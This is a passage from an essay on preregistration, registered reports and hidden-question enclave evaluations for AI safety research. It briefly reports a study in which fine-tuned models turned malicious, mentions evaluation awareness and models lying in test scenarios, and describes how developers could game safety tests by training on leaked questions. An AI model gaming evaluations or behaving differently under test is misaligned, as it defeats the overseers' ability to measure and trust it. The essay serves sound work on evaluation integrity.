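| Facts about AI systems | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

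On the three safety benchmarks, the same models scored between 5 and 20 points safer when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from multiple-choice options. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could account for part of the gap. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but labels the experiment exploratory because the idea for it came from the main results.

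Companies sometimes change the format of real tests for dangerous abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI reasonably wanted a harder and more realistic test, so it turned the multiple-choice questions in a published biology benchmark into open-ended ones. But a similar change lowered scores by 9 points on Gringras's general-knowledge questions, and a drop of that size could take a model from just above a level of concern to just below it. A company that sets such a level in advance therefore has to set the test's format in advance too.

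The scoring rule mattered even more. Gringras checked five exploratory findings by classifying refusals with both the model judge and a simple keyword search. Only one finding came out much the same under both methods. The keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated the other four. DeepSeek's model appeared to soften its safety boundaries by 14.2 points under the keyword search, but the judge's classifications showed a change of 3.6 points in the other direction. The apparent rate at which sub-questions leaked information was 39.3% under the keyword search and 4.4% under the judge.

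The registered plan named the model judge as the scorer, but an earlier version of the paper used keywords, and Gringras later went back to the plan. Registration did not stop the mistake from reaching readers, but it provided a dated commitment to the better method, made before anyone knew which findings would depend on it. If the plan had left the scorer open, switching from keywords to a judge would have looked like another attempt to get a different answer.

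### A registered test that measured the wrong thing

The original plan contained a worse mistake. Its 500 questions meant to test sycophancy instead asked for facts about AI systems, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, a standard component of language models. After collecting some data, Gringras used an addendum to the registration to replace them with 500 questions in which a user expresses an opinion and the model can either go along with it or not. The old questions became a control to test whether scaffolds interfere with factual recall.

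Readers should be suspicious when a researcher replaces a measure partway through a study. In this case, though, anyone can see what was wrong with the old questions by reading them, without knowing the results. It seems reasonable to require that researchers be able to justify any change to a registered plan to someone who has not seen the data. Using the old questions as a control is harder to defend by that standard. Researchers normally choose a control in advance, and these questions became one only because they had failed as a measure.

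Preregistration works best when researchers already have good measures and might be tempted to misuse them. Safety researchers often don't have good measures yet, and if they preregister a bad one, the study will use it unless someone checks the plan first. A referee reviewing this study as a registered report would have needed to read only ten questions in the file to check its measure.

Writing down what counts as failure might also have helped. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for a $5 million grant programme on how AI affects its users, asks applicants to state precisely what they are measuring, including what would count as a pass or a fail. For example, someone who wrote "the model fails if it adopts the user's opinion" beside a question about self-attention would notice that the user had not expressed an opinion.

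Gringras lists nine departures from the plan and marks four as resolved because the paper's current version follows the plan on those points. The others include a different statistical model, a sixth AI model added before the unblinding, and far fewer alternative analyses than planned. A configuration error also limited all answers to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolded answers. This error could have affected the comparison, because an answer cut short may count as unsafe. A second registered study was supposed to use new questions, but all 600 of its questions also appeared in the main study, and Gringras did not run the registered tests. The paper presents those results as descriptive only.

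Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the software for the study and was also one of the models tested, another complication that no plan could remove. Excluding Opus 4.6 reduced the map-reduce drop from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

The main finding has held up well despite the many changes. Gringras repeated the analysis in 18 ways, with different benchmarks, models and treatments of unreadable answers, and map-reduce was significantly worse in all of them. It also did worse in 249 of a broader set of 256 analyses. Anchoring in Vaccaro's simulation would have failed this sort of check, because it could be positive, negative or absent depending on the version. Gringras had also registered four predictions about particular benchmarks, but the data supported only one.

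### When another run costs a dollar

The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense for ordinary experiments because they are expensive. When a run costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro, who quotes them, argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer stops people from trying every version of an experiment. Vaccaro also points to systematic reviews of published studies, which cost almost nothing to reanalyse. Medical researchers register those anyway, because they have so much freedom in choosing which studies to include.

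At Horton's prices, all 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours to run one after another. A researcher could search them all for one that produces the result they want, but a sceptical reader could run the same search, and an honest researcher could publish every result. Horton and his colleagues reasonably argue that if the full range of results is public, it matters little which version the researcher had in mind at the start. Vaccaro accepts a similar view and suggests that researchers register the whole set of versions along with a rule for combining them.

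Publishing the code for the final version is not enough, because it does not show the versions the author abandoned. Referees could look for those versions, but few have the time.

The argument based on easy reruns is weakest for the tests that matter most to safety, because outsiders usually can't repeat a company's tests for dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, since the company may have used private questions, private software or an unreleased version of the model. Results on public benchmarks are often hard to repeat too. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the sampling settings.

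Another objection is that researchers can explore first and register later. They could try 15 prompts, find one that works, register it as their plan and then "test" it. Even with no real effect, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed 54% of the time, by the same calculation that gave 23% for five tries earlier.

This is a bigger problem with models than with people. In a psychology experiment, the registered study recruits new participants, so a lucky result in the pilot will probably disappear. A model set to answer with as little randomness as possible will give nearly the same answers to the same questions every time, so the registered run just repeats the pilot.

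Vaccaro's template deals with this by requiring researchers to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that they have not started collecting data. Researchers can still lie, but a dated false statement is easier to expose than a vague omission. The date alone can prove very little. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report the abilities of AI models, states that its plan was time-stamped before the manuscript went online. The authors may well have written the plan before they had any data, but the timestamp doesn't show this, because they could have had results before the manuscript went online.

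### Registering a test for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a much stronger safeguard. Researchers would develop their method on current models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they couldn't have tuned the method to that model. New models appear so often that the median wait would have been 10 days.

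Thomas and colleagues tried the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, so people had written all of them. In the other, models were asked to choose which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day was the right answer about half of the time. The researchers used 11 setups, which differed in features such as the prompt and the sampling settings. A setup produced a false finding if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the diaries.

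Of the 23 false findings about reviews, 17 (74%) disappeared on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 (73%) about diaries. Thomas and colleagues then registered the whole procedure and waited for the next release. Of the seven setups that had given false findings on the previous model, only one did so on the new model.

The diary figure is less impressive than it looks because many of these false findings were probably luck. Coin flips would pick the later day for at least 53 of 100 diaries in 31% of attempts. About 24% of all usable combinations of model and setup reached the 53% threshold, and 27% of those did so again on the next model, so having worked once made a setup hardly any more likely to work again. Retesting the same model on fresh diaries might therefore have removed most of the false findings too. In the reviews, by contrast, only about 12% of combinations gave a false finding,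 but 26% of these recurred, which suggests that some setups did push successive models towards the wrong answer.

The method is also better suited to studies that use models as measuring instruments, as Thomas and colleagues did, than to studies of the models themselves, which make up most safety research. The number of calories in a diary does not depend on which model reads it. But if one model deceives its users in a test and the next one doesn't, the first result may have been a fluke, or the developer may have fixed the problem.

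An AI company could also finish and register its dangerous-capability tests using its current model before it trains the next one. Staff would then be unable to adjust the questions or scoring to get a reassuring result. Methods developed on the old model might not bring out everything the new one can do, so the plan could let testers add stronger elicitation methods later, provided they also report the score from the original method.

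### Plans for testing dangerous abilities

Several groups have written general protocols for preregistering evaluations. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the planning phase, before they collect any data, and explain every departure from it in the final report. They may revise earlier decisions as long as the original plan stays on record. *PREP-Eval* places pilot tests after registration, whereas Vaccaro places them before. Piloting after registration makes it harder to hide a long search in the pilot, but more plans will need changing.

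It is too early to say how well the protocol works. The authors illustrate it with one imaginary study and five that other researchers had already completed, so the examples can't show whether it would have changed what a team did. There is slightly more evidence that researchers would tolerate it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes a similar procedure that six doctoral students in machine learning tried on a practice problem, and five saw clear value in it. Carro and colleagues also report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses preregistration to speed up its work.

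Safety testers have a special reason to keep their plans private, because a public list of questions about pathogens could help people who want to cause harm and would let developers train on the answers. Carro and colleagues therefore allow evaluators to register privately and show the plan only to a review board or another trusted party. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered, could make such a plan harder to change unnoticed. *PROMPT* (2026), a registered and blinded study of prompts for medical AI, deposited hashes in its public archive along with its prompts and scoring keys. An AI company could publish only the hash of its test plan and let an auditor check it against the plan later. It would also have to promise to file only one plan for each test, since otherwise it could publish ten hashes and reveal only the plan that turned out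 best.

McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard for the final report. They ask companies to state which results would have shown that a model has a dangerous ability and which would have ruled it out. Companies should also say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could fully meet it with a poor test. But readers would at least learn whether the company chose its 50% threshold before or after seeing the 12% result.

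These questions matter most in human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with the tools they already have, such as a search engine. Many of these studies assign participants at random, as a drug trial does. Anthropic ran a controlled trial for its Claude 4 models to test whether they helped people plan and acquire biological weapons. Such trials need human volunteers and can take weeks, so nobody can quietly run 2,430 versions, and the objection that experiments are easy to rerun doesn't apply.

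The main danger in an uplift trial is an uninformative null result. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete the task with a search engine, and 15 of another 100 complete it with a search engine and the model. The difference of 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so a company could truthfully report that it found no significant uplift. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +12.7 points, so the model might have more than doubled the success rate.

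An equivalence margin like the one Gringras registered would prevent that reading. If the company had committed to treating the model as dangerous unless it could rule out an increase of 5 points, this trial would not have cleared the model. With that commitment in the plan, a reviewer who saw only the plan could also have told the company that 100 people in each group was too few. Even if the model made no difference, the company would need about 450 in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point increase.

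## Arguments over accepting alignment research on its design

A referee who read Gringras's plan in advance might have noticed that it contained the wrong questions, but AI researchers have had few chances for that kind of review. In *The Case Against Registered Reports*, Gundersen (2021) looked at the submission rules of the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports.

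Despite the article's title, Gundersen could not build a case against the format and wanted journals to adopt it. But the article lists four kinds of work that the format doesn't suit: theory, exploratory studies, new ideas that researchers want to publish quickly, and papers for conferences with a single annual deadline. Alignment research includes a lot of all four, so the format's value depends on how much other work the field produces.

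### What supporters hope to gain

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) recommended registered reports for research on how computers process language, mainly because of publication bias.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI papers appear so fast, and with such weak standards, that policymakers can't tell which findings to trust, and that companies could exploit the confusion to influence regulation. By their count, the yearly number of papers in information and computer science rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 20% in psychology. They want publishers of AI research to require preregistration.

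Not all of their examples from other fields support this. One is a 2010 economics paper that linked high government debt to slow growth and that governments used to justify spending cuts. Researchers who tried to replicate it found missing data and calculation mistakes. Preregistration would not have prevented either problem, though open data might have exposed the mistakes sooner. Their example from cancer biology is stronger. A team that tried to repeat 193 experiments found no paper with a protocol detailed enough to work from. The team was able to repeat 50 of the experiments, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers.

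Policymakers might get much of the benefit from a simple registry of the tests researchers have started. A journal's promise to publish matters more to researchers, who otherwise have little reason to write up a failure.

### Two workshops that tried it

Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues tested the format in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In *The pre-registration experiment* (2020), they complained that the field rewards papers for beating the previous best score on a standard test. Authors therefore leave out their failures, and other groups waste time repeating them.

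The organisers ran a second round in 2021, and their guide, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, sets out the timetable. Authors submitted proposals of up to five pages, without results, by 19 September. Reviewers had about a week to read them, and the organisers announced decisions on 22 October. The authors presented their proposals at the workshop in December and had until early May to run the experiments and submit a full paper. Reviewers would then check that the authors had made a good-faith attempt to do what they had proposed.

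The first round went fairly well. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 completed papers, including seven of the eight that authors had presented as talks at the proposal stage. In *The pre-registration workshop*, written before the second round, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the first a successful pilot and said they had received a number of requests to repeat it. They accepted ten proposals for the second round, but only three became papers in the final volume, according to the entry *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) in dblp, an index of computer-science publications. No further round seems to have followed.

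The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time, or lost interest after a disappointing result. The workshop's design probably gave teams less reason to finish, because they could present at a major conference before running the main experiments. A journal that offers registered reports usually publishes the paper only after the work is complete. Still, the workshop's list of accepted proposals is public, so anyone can see which seven are missing.

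None of the 26 completed papers was about alignment. The closest were two from 2020 on how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

### Whether alignment research has the problem

When the Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on aligning AI, announced its plans in 2026, a reader asked whether it would accept papers based on their experimental setup to reduce publication bias. One of its managing editors thought this was probably a low priority. The journal wanted foundational work, which the editor expected to be less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology or economics. The editor compared the idea to preregistering numerical work in mathematics, and asked to hear more from anyone who thought publication bias was a serious problem in alignment research.

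There is very little direct evidence on publication bias in alignment research. Nobody seems to have counted how often alignment papers report success, or followed a set of projects from the start to see which were published. In psychology, 44% of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. A similar comparison for alignment would need a body of registered studies, which doesn't exist yet. Someone could instead take the list of projects at a training programme for alignment researchers and check two years later which had led to a paper.

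Alignment research may have the same reliability problems as other machine learning research, since alignment researchers use similar methods and often publish at the same conferences. Gundersen cites reviews that failed to reproduce many results on recommender systems, and others that found claimed improvements in image generation to be illusory. But poor reproducibility can come from careless work as well as from selective publication.

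Selective reporting could also skew alignment research in two directions, because researchers with a new safety technique want it to work and researchers looking for misbehaviour want to find it. If a team tries 20 scenarios and reports only the one in which the model lied, the report is true, but readers can't tell how unusual the lie was.

Alignment researchers do publish some failures. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people might understand. The team tested whether the tool helped detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages absent from the detector's training data. A much simpler method, a linear classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders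 lower priority.

An earlier example is debate, a proposal to help people supervise AI by having two systems argue for opposite answers. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two papers in 2022 reporting that debates written by people did not help readers answer hard questions about a text they had little time to read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same collection of questions, with language models as debaters, and found that debate helped human judges a great deal. Because the earlier failures were public, other researchers could ask why the results differed.

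These cases show that alignment researchers can publish null results, but nobody knows how many others went unpublished. A well-known team at a large company can also publish a failure with little risk, and readers will assume that it did the work competently, but a student has neither advantage.

### Theory and the new journal's rules

The managing editor's argument is strong for theoretical research. A valid proof remains valid even if the author tried 50 others first, whereas an experiment that succeeded on the fiftieth attempt may well be a fluke. Gundersen also thinks it makes no sense to register theoretical research.

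However, Gundersen cites a survey in which 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental rather than theoretical. The editor's argument also doesn't cover the rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems that fall within the journal's scope.

The Alignment Journal says in its current policy that it wants more negative results, such as impossibility theorems, refutations of published findings, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a clear reason. But it has no track for accepting papers before their results exist, and two of its rules would make such a track awkward. Authors must post a preprint under their own names before submitting, so a referee could usually find the results even if the editors removed them from the manuscript. A paper must also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, which is hard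 to judge without knowing its results.

The editors also reject some kinds of paper without review. These include benchmark papers and evaluations of what models can do or tend to do, unless they come with a theoretical advance. This may be a sensible use of a small journal's effort, but it excludes many of the experiments most open to selective reporting, and researchers who run them will have to seek advance review elsewhere.

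### Surprise findings

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, the sceptic Socart and the supporter Zeny. Socart describes a study which found that a language model could transfer what it had learned in one language to others, most easily between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have known in advance which features of a language would matter. Zeny replies that exploratory work like this would not have to be registered. Socart then worries that if registered papers look more trustworthy, supervisors will push students towards testing hypotheses and away from exploring, a shift Zeny would welcome.

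Alignment researchers have good reason to protect exploration. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment. They had trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. They found this by accident, so no plan could have included it.

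A referee could, however, have reviewed the next experiment in advance, because it had an obvious comparison and a clear prediction. To find out why the malicious behaviour occurred, the researchers trained another model on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user had requested it for a computer-security class. That model showed almost none of the behaviour.

Søgaard and colleagues also describe how a rigid plan could do harm. In their example, two researchers, Ann and Bob, expect the same technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a rival does better and publishes that result, pretending she had expected it. Bob keeps looking for new datasets until his favourite wins. Bob's conduct is worse because he misleads readers about which technique works, while Ann misleads them only about her prediction. A journal that held authors to their original hypothesis might tempt more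 of them to behave like Bob. Registered reports avoid this by letting Ann publish the failed prediction and report the rival's success as an exploratory finding.

Researchers can also leave room for exploration by registering twice. Under the procedure in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, they register the problem and the measure of success before training a model, experiment freely during training, and then register the finished method before running it once on the test data. This could suit researchers developing a safety technique. But three of the six doctoral students who tried the procedure described going back to the test data when they considered what they would do after a disappointing test score. Someone other than the researchers should probably hold that data.

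### Dangerous results and private work

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a public registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication. One advantage is that AI systems could learn from thousands of small null results that no person has time to read. But Scher notes that some results might be too dangerous to publish, and that withholding the results of a registered study could itself reveal information.

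An example with invented numbers shows how much outsiders might learn from unpublished results. Suppose researchers register 100 studies, each testing a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards. Twenty of the methods work, and the researchers withhold all 20 results. The other 80 methods fail, and 8 of those studies go unpublished for ordinary reasons. An outsider who notices that a study is missing can infer that its method probably worked, because 20 of the 28 missing studies (71%) tested methods that worked.

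The inference is much weaker if ordinary studies often go missing too. If 58% of the failed studies disappeared, as 58% of the hypotheses in the economics registry did, about 66 studies would be missing and only 30% of them would have worked, not far above the 20% an outsider would have assumed at the start. So a registry would leak more if it had a good publication record.

If a result might be too dangerous to publish in full, authors and referees could agree beforehand which details to leave out. For instance, they could publish how often a method worked but not the method itself. Somebody other than the authors should decide whether a result is too dangerous, since the authors could otherwise use the exception to withhold an embarrassing one. Keeping the plan itself private, as some evaluators already propose, would prevent outsiders from noticing that a result had been withheld.

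Scher also worried that obvious gaps in a registry would point novices towards dangerous research, but conceded that the same argument would count against any clear map of the field.

A public registry would also miss private work, including much of what AI companies do. This limits what a registry can show about the whole field, but it is no reason to leave out university research. A company could register its experiments internally and publish how many it registered and how many it reported each year.

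### Reviewers' time and the status of null results

Scher concluded that the registry did not seem a very good idea, given the effort it would take and its chances of success. It would need support from many researchers, and the people best qualified to review plans might have better things to do. In the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, Socart similarly argues that early review might save computing time but not working hours, because the reviewers are researchers themselves. Zeny answers that commenting on a short plan is quick compared with writing up a whole study, and that reviewers who have already seen the plan will review the finished paper faster.

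The Alignment Journal's planned payments to reviewers give a rough idea of the cost. In April 2026 its founders expected to pay about $500 to $2,000 per review, and thought an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Even if a second round of review doubled the $3,000, it would add only 1.5% to 6% to the cost of the research. One early review that stopped a badly designed experiment could save enough to pay for many others. Paying reviewers doesn't increase the number of experts, though, and some reviewers, such as government employees, may not be allowed to accept payment.

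Low status is a harder problem. Scher pointed out that researchers may not bother to write up null results for a journal their colleagues don't respect. Readers also learn almost nothing from a failure if they suspect the researcher was incompetent, so a registry would need some check on quality.

One reason to prefer registered reports to the plain registry is that referees vouch for a study's design before anyone knows that the result is null. The outcome-neutral conditions then show whether the researcher carried out the plan properly. This would help a student much more than it would help Google DeepMind.

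Scher suggested two easier alternatives: respected researchers could speak up for null results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. In the experiment on economists described earlier, adding money to a partly completed form had no more effect than the form alone. This suggests that funders might do better to help with the writing.

Søgaard and colleagues suggest that preregistration could worsen publication bias, because researchers who must name their hypothesis in advance may choose one that is almost certain to succeed. A promise to publish whatever the result should weaken this motive. The 44% success rate of registered reports in psychology also suggests that researchers using this format don't usually choose such safe hypotheses.

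### Asking experts to predict the result

Some researchers use an easier method that works even after the experiment is finished. Before publishing, they ask other experts to predict the results. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt recommended this in 2019, partly because a null result is more interesting when experts expected a large effect.

Betley, Evans and colleagues did something similar before they released their paper on emergent misalignment. They gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real findings with others that the team had made up or not tested. Researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising, so critics would find it hard to say afterwards that everyone had known. Hiding the real findings was a good precaution, because people who know which result is real may adjust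 their answers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected forecasts for a trial of early-2025 AI programming tools. METR randomly allowed or forbade the tools on each of 246 tasks, which 16 experienced developers carried out on software projects they knew well. Economists predicted that the tools would reduce completion time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers took 19% longer with the tools. Without the forecasts, readers might have thought this a minor finding about a small group of programmers.

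Forecasts measure how surprising a result is, but not how many analyses the authors tried. A team could search through 50 results, pick the strangest and truthfully report that no expert expected it. If anything, the surprise is then a reason to want a registered replication.

### The studies that suit it best

Registered reports work best for alignment studies that address a specific question about an existing method. The comparison of sparse autoencoders with a simpler detector is a good example, because referees could have agreed on the data, the measure of success and the fairness of the comparison before anyone ran it. Replications on newer models and follow-ups to accidental discoveries also suit the format.

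Studies with human participants may gain the most from being accepted on their design. Testing whether debate helps people judge AI answers can take months, and the researchers can't easily run the study again if the design turns out to be poor. The 2021 NeurIPS workshop took 33 days from the proposal deadline to the decision, which is tolerable for a study of that length but far too long for an experiment that takes an afternoon.

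Results-blind review is more practical for quick experiments. In *Results Blind Reviewing*, Beel et al. (2023) propose it for conferences on search engines and recommender systems. Because researchers can finish the work before they submit it, the process fits a single conference deadline.

Funders judge projects before the results exist, but they usually have no say in whether the results are published. A funder and a journal could review the same plan together, with one set of referees deciding on both the grant and publication. The funder could also hold back the final payment until the researchers posted their results, whatever they were. That might have produced a few of the seven papers missing from the 2021 workshop.

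Advance review is a poor fit for urgent warnings. A researcher who finds a dangerous fault in a widely used model should tell the developer at once. Referees can review the plan for a follow-up study while the developer works on a fix.

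## Outside testing with hidden questions and agreed publication

Journals have little control over tests of new commercial models, because AI companies run those tests themselves or invite outsiders to run them. An outside tester depends on the company for access to the model, and often for permission to publish. A company that wants a good result can interfere before the test, by training its model on the questions, or afterwards, by delaying or cutting the report. In 2026 companies and evaluators tried new protections against both.

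### Why evaluators hide their questions

An evaluator who tests a commercial model normally sends the questions to the company's servers, where the company can read them. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator cannot check that it keeps this promise. Questions can also get into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

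Suppose a model complies with 10% of the 1,000 harmful requests in a test. The developer obtains half the requests and trains the model to refuse them, which doesn't change how it responds to any others. The model now complies with only 50 of the 1,000, so it looks twice as safe, but it still complies with 10% of the requests it wasn't trained on.

The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need a copy of the model's weights, which were expensive for the company to produce and would be very valuable to a thief. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights so that it could keep its questions secret.

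In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way around the problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the method to keeping an exam paper from the student. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety test produced by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with prompts it wrote itself, to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore in particular. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied the program that coordinated the tests.

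### How the enclave works

Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the owner can't read. The protection comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

The chip also computes a hash of the software it is running and signs the hash. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. An outsider can then compare the signed hash with the hash of the agreed software. If someone has added a line that copies the questions to another computer, the hashes won't match.

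Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code that puts them to the model.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud provider and starts it. Whoever does this can also switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for the signed hash and check it.
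4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real files and code. Either side may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reads what it can of the other's code and decides whether to approve it. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
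7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in the pilots, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test.

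Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had rehearsed the method in 2024 using only public materials. They ran GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five questions from a biology dataset. The rehearsal could show whether the software worked, but neither side was putting confidential material at risk, so the 2026 pilots were a better test of whether a company's lawyers and security staff would accept the arrangement.

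### The trust that remains

An enclave still requires trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire to defeat it. Evaluators can take the most reassurance from this when the cloud provider has no stake in the test. In the pilots, though, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and operated the service that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that evaluators had to trust the company more because the pilots relied on this service.

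The pilots also fell short of the full procedure. Google's code for running Gemini contains proprietary parts, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or check all of it against the approved list, and it went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get an identical copy, which would have been the surest way to confirm what was running.

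Despite these weaknesses, the arrangement protected the evaluators much better than a promise to delete the questions would have. It made an accidental leak into training data far less likely, and Google would have had to subvert its own security product to leak the questions deliberately. An evaluator who wanted more assurance could insist on using another company's cloud, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's computers with its weights.

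The technical report gives no scores, costs or duration for either test. It puts the extra computing at less than 5%, based on earlier measurements by the chip company NVIDIA, and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main burden. Standard contracts and software might reduce that burden. Testing the largest models is a harder problem because they need many processors working together. The AVERI test used a single graphics processor, and nobody has yet run this kind of test across a large cluster.

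### What the word "blind" covers

A double-blind AI evaluation stops the developer from training on the questions, but it is not outcome-blind review. AVERI's staff knew that the answers came from Gemini, although the medical use of "double-blind" might suggest otherwise, and they learned the results as they graded. A reviewer who read their report later would also know the results.

The enclave also does not oblige anyone to publish. The two sides decide who receives the result, and they need a separate contract to settle who may make it public. If only the developer sees the score, it could withhold a bad one.

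Hidden questions don't prevent selective reporting either. Trask and colleagues mention a leading company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published the top scorer. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would average about two standard errors above the true level. A company could do the same in an enclave while the questions stayed secret, but the evaluator would know, because nothing runs until the evaluator approves it.

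That requirement could be useful for preregistration. Both sides approve the test code before any answers exist, so the signed hash could serve the same purpose as the published hash of a test plan, provided the two sides also published the number of runs. But AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so the plan would also have to set the grading rules in advance.

The model in the enclave might also differ from the one customers use. An evaluator who can't see the weights could check by sending the same harmless prompts to both and comparing the replies. Hidden questions also don't prevent evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise a request for a bomb recipe as a typical test question even if it has never seen that particular request.

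### Fixing the terms before the findings

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company. They can look for problems that no list of questions would reveal, for example by reading training records or talking to engineers. The company can't hide much from a good embedded evaluator, so what readers learn depends largely on what the evaluator may publish under the contract.

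The heads of several large AI companies called for embedded evaluators in September 2026. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to make this credible. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. They also say an AI company should not own the evaluator or do other significant business with it. The company could request redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and the redaction process would have a time limit.

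The ban on tying an evaluator's payment to its findings is the easiest condition to meet, but it achieves little by itself. Even when the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an evaluator can realise that it could lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. The signatories evidently saw this, because they also want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

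Evaluators differ on whether to take payment from the companies they evaluate. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks for the market rate, as an established auditing industry would, but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. METR's policy removes one source of pressure, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for future access.

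### What each company may cut or delay

Anthropic set out its terms for outside evaluators in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI used to control publication more tightly. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers needed its approval to publish results obtained before a model's release. It also had the final say over its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

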